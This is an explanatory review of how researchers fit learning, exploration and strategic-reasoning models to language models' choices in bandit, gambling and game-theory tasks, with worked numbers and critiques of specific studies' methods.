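|---|---|
| Asymmetric learning | One learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones |
| Relative values | A reward counts partly by how it compares with the other option's reward |
| Repetition bias | The option chosen last gets a bonus, whatever it paid |
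| Directed exploration | An option gets a bonus for being uncertain |
| Random exploration | No new term: a lower choice precision means more of it |

In the example above, a learning rate of 0.4 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones first raises the estimate to 0.7 and then lowers it only to 0.63. After one win and one loss, the asymmetric learner's estimate is therefore above its starting value, while the basic learner's is slightly below.

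This difference affects the next choice. Suppose the other machine still has a value of 0.5 and the choice precision is 5. The asymmetric learner plays the same machine a third time with probability 0.66, and the basic learner does so with probability 0.46. If a language model often stays with a machine after a win followed by a loss, the asymmetric equation will fit better.

A repetition bias can produce the same behaviour. If the basic learner's softmax rule adds 0.81 to the score of whichever machine it played last, it also makes the third play with probability 0.66. The two explanations differ after a switch, because the first machine keeps its inflated value while the bonus moves to the machine just chosen. A researcher who wants to claim that a model learns more from good news should therefore include a repetition term in at least one of the competing equations.

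### Learning more from good surprises

Schubert and colleagues ran the 96-visit task 50 times with Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, at a temperature of zero. The machines paid out with a probability of 0.25 or 0.75. On average, Claude earned 0.09 dollars less than the better machine would have paid on the first visit, and 0.05 dollars less on the last. People in an earlier experiment improved by about the same amount. The equation with two learning rates fitted much better than the one with a single rate, giving a rate of 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. People showed the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

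With rates this far apart, the estimates become too optimistic. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average estimate for a machine that wins with probability $p$ settles at

$$\bar V = \frac{p\,\alpha^{+}}{p\,\alpha^{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha^{-}}$$

where $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$ are the rates for good and bad surprises. With the rates for Claude, a machine that wins a quarter of the time looks as if it wins 74% of the time, and one that wins three quarters of the time looks like 96%. The order is still correct, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 22.

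The asymmetry depended on the task. In a second experiment, the prompt also reported what the unchosen machine would have paid. For that machine, bad surprises had more influence than good ones. Both patterns favour the choice already made, so Schubert and colleagues tried a simpler equation with one rate for results that confirmed the choice and one for results that contradicted it. This equation fitted better than one with four separate rates. In a third experiment, half of the results came from visits on which "someone else" had played a machine picked at random. The model learned equally from good and bad surprises in these results. Its rates for its own choices were 0.35 and 0.08, so the 0.87 from the first experiment did not hold even for the same model on a similar task.

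Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could produce these patterns. An obvious candidate is repetition bias, which none of their equations included. A model that tends to repeat its own choices will seem to ignore losses on the machine it chose and wins on the other one, but it will not seem to do so after someone else's plays.

They also trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in the same three tasks. These networks earned more than Claude or people did and showed the same three patterns, so the asymmetry may be a good strategy in such tasks. They left open whether language models keep the asymmetry in tasks where it does harm.

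In other tasks, models can respond more strongly to bad news than to good news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) had models revise a patient's estimated risk as new evidence arrived. Signs that the patient was getting worse moved the estimates more than equally strong signs of improvement. A low risk has more room to rise than to fall, which can explain part of such a gap, but under strong evidence the gap remained after a correction for this. The task has no choices or rewards, so the finding doesn't contradict the bandit result, but it does rule out describing language models in general as optimistic learners.

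### Values that depend on the alternative

A reward of 18 dollars may seem good next to 15 and poor next to 24. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested whether such comparisons affect what language models learn. They adapted five bandit tasks from experiments with people and ran them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-70b-chat and Mixtral-8x7B. Each model did each task 30 times with each of two prompt versions, for a total of 1,200 runs.

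One of the tasks had eight machines in four fixed pairs. Their average payoffs in dollars were 15 and 18, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. In the training phase, the model chose within these pairs and saw what both machines paid. In the transfer test, it chose between all possible pairs and got no feedback. During training, the 21-dollar machine paid less on average than its partner, while the 18-dollar machine paid more than its partner. An agent that has learned only which machine is better in each training pair will wrongly choose the 18-dollar machine over the 21-dollar one.

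The standard prompt listed the two payoffs of each round neutrally, and the second version added an explicit comparison between them. Adding the comparisons raised accuracy, averaged over tasks and models, from .746 to .815 in training but lowered it from .771 to .734 in the transfer test. The comparisons made it easier to learn which machine in a pair was better but harder to learn how much each machine paid.

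The loss was much larger where the two kinds of value conflicted. In the eight-machine task, the transfer test has 16 pairs of a former winner and a former loser. An ideal chooser picks the winner in ten of them, or 62.5%. The language models picked the winner 72.1% of the time with the standard prompt and 92.6% with the comparisons. In the six pairs where the former loser was the better choice, they therefore chose wrongly at least a quarter of the time with the standard prompt and at least 80% of the time with the comparisons.

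By this measure, the comparisons prompt produced a relative value bias in four of the five tasks. The fifth task could not have revealed this bias because it contained no conflicting pairs (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, the journal version of the study).

To model the bias, Hayes and colleagues replaced the reward in the learning equation with a mixture:

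$$v = (1-\omega)\,x^{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x^{\text{rel}}$$

The first term scales the reward between the lowest and highest payoffs seen so far in the task. The second does the same using only the current round's payoffs, so with two machines it is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower one. The parameter $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison.

A small weight is enough to cause errors. If payoffs have ranged from 12 to 39 dollars, 18 dollars is worth 0.22 on the absolute scale and 21 dollars is worth 0.33. Once $\omega$ exceeds 0.1, the 18-dollar machine has the higher learned value. Estimates of $\omega$ across all tasks and models averaged 0.13 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons. At 0.26, the 18-dollar machine has a slightly higher learned value than the 27-dollar one.

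Hayes and colleagues compared eight models, which differed in whether they used relative values, whether they had one learning rate or two, and whether choice precision was the same in both phases. In every task but one, models with relative values fit best most often. The models with two learning rates used one for confirming results and the other for contradicting results, as Schubert and colleagues had done, and the estimates showed a similar pattern (0.48 and 0.17 respectively with the standard prompt). Hayes and colleagues also estimated a bias towards the machine named first in the question, which would be chosen 76% of the time if the learned values were equal. They had randomised the order, so this bias added noise but did not favour any particular machine.

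Two learning rates alone reproduced only part of the relative value effect. They did so because they make a chooser repeat earlier choices, which were mostly the better option in their pair.

Some evidence also comes from inside a network. Hayes and colleagues ran the eight-machine task on Gemma-7B, a model without conversational training. They tested whether the activity of each of the 3,072 units in its last hidden layer varied with the difference in relative or absolute value. The comparisons raised the share of units that tracked relative value from 3% to 72% and lowered the share that tracked absolute value from 19% to 2%. Gemma picked former winners 91% of the time with the comparisons but 61% with the standard prompt, slightly below the ideal rate. The paper nevertheless describes the bias as robust in this model.

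In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, an instruction to estimate the average payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Models that reason before they answer might therefore show little of it, but this would need a new test.

### Newer models, without and with reasoning

All the models in these two studies are now obsolete. Wang, Ward and Zhang tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), using a simpler task with two planets, X and Y, that might hold gold coins. They did 200 runs of 100 trials each for every combination of model, payoff scheme and sampling settings. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

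When both planets paid with probability 0.25, there was nothing to gain from preferring either. DeepSeek divided its choices almost evenly on average across runs, but at a temperature of zero it chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its runs. The figure was 95% for Gemini and 90% for GPT-4.1. The models nearly always started with X and rarely switched after a planet paid nothing. DeepSeek and Gemini did so 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 9% of the time.

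When planet X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and planet Y with probability 0.25, each model collected between 72 and 75 rewards per 100 trials with the best settings. These scores may not reflect fast learning, because X was the better planet in every run of this condition and the models picked X first anyway. A model that always answered X without reading the results would have collected 75 on average. A version with the better planet listed second would have separated learning from a bias toward the first option.

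Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted the basic Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learning rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.22 with equal payoffs and from 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. Choice precision was at or near 5, the maximum the fit allowed, in all settings but one. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

The first half of this conclusion is doubtful. With rewards coded as 0 and 1, a planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has an average value of about 0.25, and one the model has never tried has a value of 0. Even at the maximum precision of 5, softmax predicts a return to the first planet only 78% of the time, but DeepSeek and Gemini returned after 97% of losses. The equation can't reproduce such persistence, and the low learning rate may partly compensate, since it stops the value from falling after a loss. Wang, Ward and Zhang recommend adding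 a repetition term to find out whether the precision estimates reach the maximum because the models really are deterministic or because the equation lacks a part. They fitted only one learning rate, so their results don't show whether the asymmetry in Claude 1.3 persists in newer models.

Sampling temperature mostly made little difference, although it should affect choice precision. This was probably because the logits were far apart. If the logit of X is 10 higher than that of Y, the model picks X more than 99% of the time at temperatures of both 1 and 2. The exception was Gemini at a temperature of 2, which earned 50 rewards instead of 74 in the unequal condition and had an estimated precision of 0.93. Most of this drop came from choosing Y more often. The paper attributes it to invalid answers, but these made up about 2% of the total and can directly account for only a small part of the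 drop.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 50 people with models that gave a one-token answer, wrote out a short chain of thought, or reasoned at length. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions from the evidence they had. Extended reasoning helped less with deciding what evidence to collect, and models still did not match people at that task.

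### Measuring exploration

That second ability is what the exploration terms measure. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* puts both kinds of exploration and repetition into one choice rule:

$$P(a_t = k) \propto \exp\Bigl\{\beta\bigl[\,Q_k(t) + \varphi\,S_k(t) + \rho\,\mathbb{1}(a_{t-1}=k)\,\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

$Q_k$ is the estimated average payoff of machine $k$, and $S_k$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A low choice precision $\beta$ means random exploration. The uncertainty bonus $\varphi$ measures directed exploration, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ applies the bonus $\rho$ only to the machine played last.

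The estimates come from a Kalman filter, which works like the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate that falls as evidence accumulates. In the first task, the rate is 0.91 for the first result from a machine, 0.48 for the second and 0.32 for the third, so the estimate is close to the average of the results so far. The researchers fixed the filter's parameters in advance and fitted only the choice rule.

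The first task lasted ten rounds and had two machines with fixed average payoffs. The second lasted 300 rounds and had four machines whose payoffs drifted. The human data came from earlier experiments, with 45 people for the first task and 31 for the second. Each version of each language model played 300 games of the first task and 15 of the second. One benchmark was the algorithm UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to machines it has tried less often. Regret here is the total over a game, not the average per choice.

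| | Choice precision | Uncertainty bonus | Repetition bonus | Regret | Uncertainty bonus, drifting payoffs | Regret, drifting payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 11.9 | −6.56 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 19.7 | −4.19 | 2,551 |
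| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 15.7 | −2.93 | 1,551 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 14.7 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

Suppose two machines have the same estimated payoff, but one has been played once and the other four times. Leaving repetition aside, the fitted equation predicts that the bonus leads people to choose the less familiar machine 66% of the time. The figure is 52% for Gemini without thinking and 82% for o3-mini at high effort, which explores more than people do.

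More exploration did not always help. In the ten-round task, reasoning increased regret in three of five comparisons between versions of the same model, including the one for o3-mini. In ten rounds, a player has little time to use what it learns, as in the horizon task that GPT-3 played. In a 300-round version of the task, the models with advanced reasoning had about as little regret as UCB. When payoffs drifted, reasoning reduced regret in all five comparisons, and Gemini came close to the human level.

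The language models' negative uncertainty bonuses in the drifting task may reflect a wrong assumption that payoffs are fixed more than a dislike of uncertainty. UCB has the most negative bonus in the table, although its formula explicitly rewards uncertainty. The fitted equation assumes that the chooser knows about the drift and grows less certain about a machine the longer it goes unplayed. UCB assumes fixed payoffs, so it avoids machines that are highly uncertain under the fitted equation. The language models' prompt did not mention drift either, and like UCB they committed to particular machines early and adjusted late.

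Random exploration has a similar problem, since any pattern the equation misses counts as noise. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) looks for missed patterns by comparing the standard equation with neural networks, which can learn patterns that nobody has specified, on data from 1,392 people doing the horizon task. The same check would work for language models.

### Near-optimal choices on gambling and card tasks

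In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used three classic tasks from clinical psychology, with new wording and payoffs to make them harder to recognise. They recruited 360 people, 120 for each task, and tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write down their reasons before each choice.

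In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks for 80 rounds. Decks A and B pay more per draw than C and D, but their penalties make them worse in the long run. All five models did better than people, and in the last ten rounds all but GPT-4o drew from C and D more than 95% of the time, compared with 62% for people. C and D have the same average payoff, but D's penalties are rarer and larger. People drew about equally from both, while Claude took D in 88% of draws and o4-mini took C in 80%.

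The fitted equation for this task differs from Rescorla-Wagner:

$$E_j(t) = A\,E_j(t-1) + \delta_j(t)\,u(t)$$

$E_j$ is the value of deck $j$, $u$ is the utility of the latest outcome, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if the player chose that deck and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues call $A$ the learning rate, but it is the share of the old value that remains after each round. A high $A$ therefore means a long memory, the opposite of a high Rescorla-Wagner learning rate. The mean $A$ was 0.71 for people and between 0.86 (GPT-4o) and 0.99 (Gemini) for the models. After ten rounds, an outcome retains about 3% of its influence for people, 21% for GPT-4o and 88% for Gemini. Comparing these values directly with the learning rates of Wang, Ward and Zhang would get the difference the wrong way round.

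The models' longer memory may come from how the task was presented. Their prompts restated every earlier choice and outcome, while people saw their scores on a results page after each round and had to keep track of the decks themselves. A fairer comparison would give people the same written list.

Outcome sensitivity, the curvature of the utility function, was 0.32 for people and 0.82 to 0.95 for the models, so the models distinguished much more sharply between large and small amounts. Average loss aversion was 1.10 for people and ranged from 0.72 for GPT-4o to 1.87 for DeepSeek-R1.

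In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many there are of each, guesses the colour and bets between 5% and 95% of the current score. The rounds are independent, so there is nothing to learn from feedback. The models almost always chose the more common colour. People raised their bets as the odds improved, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds, and Gemini usually bet less than 30%.

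Li and colleagues describe the flat bets as a failure to adjust to risk, but their own benchmark for optimal play is to bet 95% every time, which maximises the average score. This strategy is reckless, because at odds of six to four, one win and one loss leave less than a tenth of the starting score. A player who maximises proportional growth would bet 20% at those odds and 80% at nine to one, which is closer to what people did. The description "near-optimal" therefore applies only to a player who doesn't mind the risk of losing almost everything.

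In this task, all five models had a higher fitted value for "probability distortion" than people did (4.3 to 5.0, against 2.9). Li and colleagues infer that the models overestimate the probability of likely events. The high values have another possible explanation, because the same parameter also determines how often the equation predicts a choice of the more common colour. A model that always makes this correct choice pushes the fitted value towards its upper limit of 5, however accurately it judges the odds.

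The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task asks players to match cards by colour, shape or number without telling them which rule applies. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. Four models got more matches right than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The fitted sensitivity to positive feedback was 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues report this gap of 0.0023 as almost 19 standard deviations, but that figure is so large only because the estimates barely vary within each group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap has no practical importance.

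They also found that people made more random errors, while most of the models made more errors by continuing to apply the old rule. Some errors from applying the old rule are unavoidable, because a player discovers the change only when that rule fails. A nearly perfect player would make almost no other errors. The pattern could therefore result from the models' accuracy, and does not by itself show that they learn differently from people.

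### What a learning rate means when the weights are fixed

"Learning" may be the wrong word, because a language model's weights do not change during a bandit task. The network processes the whole transcript again for each choice, and it carries no running estimate from one round to the next except through the text. If the researcher deletes the list of results, the model loses everything it has "learned", whereas a person who loses their notes still remembers something. The choices do not prove that the network calculates a value and updates it by a fraction of the surprise.

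The fitted learning rate is better understood as a summary of how the model uses the history in its prompt. As the weighted average above showed, a rate of 0.25 means that each result has three quarters of the influence of the one after it. A researcher can test this claim about behaviour by changing an old result in the transcript and measuring how much the probability of the next choice changes.

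*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) measures the influence of past observations more directly. The researchers showed small open-weight models a series of observations, such as rolls of a biased die, and read the models' predicted probabilities after each one. They then fitted a discount factor, which measures how quickly older observations lose influence compared with ideal updating. This method needs no rewards or choices, so choice precision and repetition can't distort the result, but it needs access to the models' probabilities.

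Fitted parameters can be a useful summary of choices even if the equation is wrong about the mechanism. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* treats them as a projection, the closest description of the choices that the equation can give. To test this idea, the paper fitted the choice rule to algorithms with known workings. One of them picks a machine at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the machine with the best average so far. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to 0.9, the estimated choice precision fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01, so this parameter correctly tracked random exploration. The estimated uncertainty bonus went from 3.3 down to −4.5 and up to 27, although the algorithm does not use uncertainty. The fit also gave a large repetition bonus at low values of $\varepsilon$, because the best machine usually stays the best.

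Tests like this show which parameters can be interpreted. They complement parameter recovery, which succeeded in the same study. Recovery simulates choices from the fitted equation itself, so it can't show what happens when the equation is wrong.

The summary also depends on the format of the history. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the added comparisons doubled the weight of relative value, although they contained no information beyond the payoffs. A learning rate fitted to choices made from a line-by-line list may not apply to an agent whose software condenses old results into a short note. The rate is still useful for predicting the next choice in transcripts of the same kind, comparing models given identical prompts, and detecting changes when a developer replaces the model. For an agent in use, the researcher should fit the equation to transcripts in the format that the agent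 will read.

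## Measuring how far a model reasons about an opponent

In a game, unlike a bandit task, a good choice depends on predicting the opponent's choice, and the opponent may be trying to predict the player's. Economists use a guessing game to measure how far players take this reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should guess 33.3, but if everyone does that, 22.2 is better, and so on down to the Nash equilibrium, where everyone picks zero.

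People rarely guess zero at first. In an experiment that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, the average first guess was about 37, so a guess near 24 would have beaten zero.

### Limited depth and limited precision

A level-k model assumes that level-0 players don't think about the others at all. They pick at random, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. A level-k player therefore guesses

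$$g_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k ,$$

which gives 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 0 to 3.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player at level $k$ expects a mixture of opponents from all lower levels, in proportion to how common those levels are, rather than only opponents exactly one level below. Researchers usually assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution, $f(k) = e^{-\tau}\tau^k/k!$, where $\tau$ is the average level. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) gives the example of $\tau = 1.5$, for which levels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio 2 to 3. A level-2 player then expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player guesses 23.9, and at higher levels the guesses level off just above 22 rather than falling to zero, because even the highest-level players expect some low-level opponents.

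Quantal response models limit how precisely a player chooses instead of how deeply it reasons. They apply the softmax choice rule to expected payoffs. If one action has an expected payoff of 3 and another has 2, a player with a choice precision of 1 picks the better one with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 0.73$. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also correctly anticipate how noisy the other players' choices are.

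The two-player guessing game shows what noise alone can do. The lower number always wins there, because two-thirds of the average lies below the midpoint of the two guesses. Let winning be worth 1 point, and let $F(s)$ be the probability that the opponent guesses below $s$. A guess of $s$ then earns $1 - F(s)$ on average, so the softmax rule makes its probability proportional to $e^{\beta(1-F(s))}$. Solving for the distribution that reproduces itself gives a median guess of

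$$\frac{100}{1 + e^{\beta/2}} .$$

The median guess is 50 for a precision of 0, 26.9 for a precision of 2, and below 1 for a precision of 10. The median of 26.9 is almost exactly the guess of the level-2 player above, although quantal response players have no limit on their depth of reasoning. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher must look at the whole distribution. Limited depth predicts guesses bunched at a few values, while quantal response predicts guesses spread over the whole range, with low numbers more common.

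### From guesses to a fitted level

The researcher first has to decide what a level-0 player does, and this decision can change the result completely. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 32B guessed 44.4 at every sampling temperature. That is less than a third of a step of reasoning if a level-0 player guesses 50, but two full steps if a level-0 player guesses 100, the highest possible number, because taking two-thirds of 100 twice gives 44.4.

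The next step is to compute the predicted choice for every level and then look for the shares of each level that make the observed choices most likely. For the guessing game, the likelihood is

$$L = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k\,\phi(g_i;\, g_k,\, \sigma) .$$

Here $g_i$ is an observed guess, $\pi_k$ is the share of answers at level $k$, and $\phi$ is a bell curve centred on that level's prediction with spread $\sigma$. In games with only a few actions, the softmax rule replaces the bell curve, and the program fits choice precision instead of $\sigma$.

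A guess of 18 lies between the predictions for levels 2 and 3. With a spread of 2, it is 2.6 times as likely to come from level 3 as from level 2. Deeper levels are harder to tell apart because their predictions are closer together (9.9, 6.6 and 4.4 for levels 4, 5 and 6). Kader and Lee therefore stop at level 4 and treat all guesses near zero as equilibrium play. If all the answers come from one language model, the shares describe how that model's answers vary, not a population.

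A fitted level is of little use if it only describes the game it was fitted to. The last step is to leave some games out of the fit, predict the choices in them, and compare the predictions with those of simple baselines such as random choice and the Nash equilibrium. If none of the equations predicts well, a program can search for a better one, as a later section describes.

### Static play

Teo tested whether language models keep to one level of reasoning or adjust as a game goes on, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at five temperatures. In the guessing game, guesses fell as model size increased for four of the six models at the three middle temperatures. The reported p-value of 0.042 is the 1-in-24 probability that four models would fall in this order by chance. The 3-billion and 32-billion models didn't fit the pattern. The 3-billion model's average guess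 was about 1 when its weights were compressed to four bits, 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. The evidence that reasoning depth grows with size is therefore weak, and researchers who run open-weight models should report how they compress them.

The second game was a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token that someone puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The language models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but announcing the final round reduced its contribution in that round at only one temperature. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level associated with the type of game and keep to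 it throughout.

Teo also told the models what the others would contribute on average. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model 0.47 to 0.70, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Teo treats this slope as a measure of reasoning depth, but it is better described as reciprocity. A contributor gets back only 0.4 of each token, so a player who cares only about their own payoff gives nothing, regardless of what the others do or how many steps the player reasons. The finding of static play may also be limited to models of this size, since frontier models in the 38-game benchmark described earlier do stop cooperating in a known last round.

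Raising the temperature spread the answers more widely around a single level of reasoning, whereas a human group's answers are spread over several levels. Pooling answers from models with different settings came closer to resembling a human group, with a relative spread of 0.179, compared with 0.109 for a single setting and 0.200 for people.

### One level across many games

Two studies from 2025 fitted reasoning levels across a wider range of games. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) first shows why points are a poor measure of reasoning. In its example, a version of Chicken, a player who chooses at random earns 0.67 points on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, while the opponent loses 0.17.

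Six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, played 15 games against each other for 30 rounds. Four of the games were classics and 11 had random payoffs. The language models' average level of reasoning ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in a level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 in a cognitive hierarchy model. Llama ranked first under the level-k model but third under the cognitive hierarchy model, so the ranking depends partly on which one is used to estimate the level.

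Each model's level varied little from one opponent to another, which Liu, Du and colleagues take as evidence that the measure is robust. But in the basic condition, the prompt contained only the payoffs and the round number. The models had no information about their opponents, so their choices could differ between opponents only by chance.

When the prompt included the results of earlier rounds, the average level rose for all six models. This doesn't necessarily mean they reasoned more deeply, because a model can choose the best reply to the opponent's last move without predicting what the opponent is thinking. Talking to an advisor, played by another copy of the same model, lowered the level of every model except DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect that the models too readily followed suggestions to cooperate.

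Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined limited depth of reasoning with limited precision of choice. In their truncated quantal response model, levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, and a level-k player has a choice precision of $\gamma k$, so players who reason more deeply also choose more precisely. $\gamma$ is meant to account for the difficulty of the game. They tested 22 language models on 13 games, with 30 answers per game, and fitted each game separately. The estimates of $\tau$ vary, as those for the basic versions of three types of game show.

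| | Competitive | Cooperation (such as Stag Hunt) | Mixed motives (such as the Prisoner's Dilemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

A low $\tau$ in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons little about its opponent, so o1's estimates don't show that it reasons deeply in one game and hardly at all in another. Defecting is the best response to either move, so every level from 1 upwards predicts defection. Level-0 players cooperate half the time, so the equation can't predict a cooperation rate above 50%. A model that deliberately cooperated every time would therefore get a $\tau$ near zero, the same as one that chose at random.

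The two parameters are also hard to separate. In a symmetric game with two actions, thirty answers yield a single number, the share of answers that choose one of the actions, and many combinations of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ reproduce it. Six models have the same estimate at the top of the scale, 4.225, in each of the two games with uncertain opponents. This looks like a ceiling that a model reaches by always choosing the same action.

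Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus's estimated reasoning depth from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game. In the only game with human data, 17 of the model configurations scored higher than people, but Jia and colleagues warn against treating this as a general ranking.

### Games built to tell levels apart

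Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, argue that many familiar games can't measure depth because several levels lead to the same action. Suppose two players divide a pile of items, and each does best by claiming whatever the other leaves. A level-1 player claims what the level-0 player left, and a level-2 player claims the rest, which is exactly the level-0 claim again. A game can measure levels up to $K$ only if the actions $a^{(k)}$ that the levels predict are all different:

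$$a^{(k_1)} \neq a^{(k_2)} \quad \text{for all } 0 \le k_1 < k_2 \le K .$$

They adapted three known games to meet this condition and added a new one. In their version of the money request game, two players each ask for 50 to 70 points and receive that amount. A player gets 24 extra points for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on.

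A model could solve this game by spotting the pattern and subtracting 2 the right number of times. This shortcut fails in the new game, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a circle and choose numbers from 1 to 20. A player earns a bonus for choosing a number 3 below the left neighbour's, and a smaller bonus for choosing one 7 above the right neighbour's. Reasoning at levels 0 to 9 gives 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. At level 4, a model that kept subtracting 3 would answer 8 instead of 18.

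Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the correct answer was the action one level above it. In the other, the model could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained some noise. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models, using the least noisy histories for the second condition.

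| Game | Opponent's level described | Past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet had the lowest score in every game when the prompt described the level, but it was within one level of the correct answer at least 91% of the time. In its written reasoning, each best response was correct, but the chain was one step too short. These errors began around when the prompts switched from describing the opponent in words to naming a level number. Sonnet may have played the named level instead of the one above it, which would be a misreading of the task rather than a limit on how deeply it can reason.

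Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply when models have to infer an opponent's level from past moves. For the two games with the lowest scores, a simpler explanation is the researchers' scoring rule. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids of 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. An opponent at level 4 bids 4 most often, so the rule counts only a bid of 5 as correct. But because the researchers added noise, this opponent also bids 5 about 23% of the time and 6 about 9% of the time. A bid of 5 therefore earns 4.0 points on average, and a bid of 6 earns 4.9. The same calculation usually puts the most profitable bid one above the "correct" one and occasionally leaves it unchanged. A player who maximised expected payoff would be marked wrong against every opponent from level 1 to level 8. The models' bids were within one of the "correct" bid in 78% to 90% of trials.

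The gap is wider in the Nash demand game, where two players claim shares of a prize of 20 and the player with the lower claim still gets 80% of it if the claims are incompatible. Against an opponent who most often claims 16, the rule requires a claim of 15, but the most profitable claim is 12. The models may therefore have responded sensibly to noisy opponents. A study that shows a model past moves should calculate the best response to those moves, not to an opponent who never errs.

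### What a guess of zero can mean

A prompt that describes the opponent's level tests whether a model can carry out a given number of reasoning steps. In an ordinary guessing game, the model also has to decide how many steps the others will take. A guess of zero could come from a model that worked out the equilibrium and expects its opponents to reason as deeply, from one that recalled the textbook answer, or from one that reasoned well but wrongly believes that ordinary people will play the equilibrium. A level-k fit assigns all three the same high level.

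Changing how the opponent is described tests what a model believes about its opponent. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play against humans, against other AI models, or against "AI models like you", 50 times each. Of these, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, with a typical median of 20 against humans and 0 against AI. Since 20 is a good guess against people, these models could forecast human play reasonably well and could also reach zero. Against all three opponents, GPT-4.1-nano had a median of 0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a median of 22. When the median stays the same, the test can't show whether a model recalled an answer or expected all opponents to be alike.

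Kim interprets the difference between opponents as self-awareness, but a belief that AI systems are more rational than people would be enough to produce the same difference. Adding the words "like you" lowered the mean guess by only about 1 and left the median unchanged in 13 of the 21 models.

People hold a similar belief. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) ran an experiment with 72 students, reported in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. The average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Both models actually guessed 50. The students' mistake did not stop them from winning. Any guess below 50 would have won, including zero, so winning is not evidence of a correct belief.

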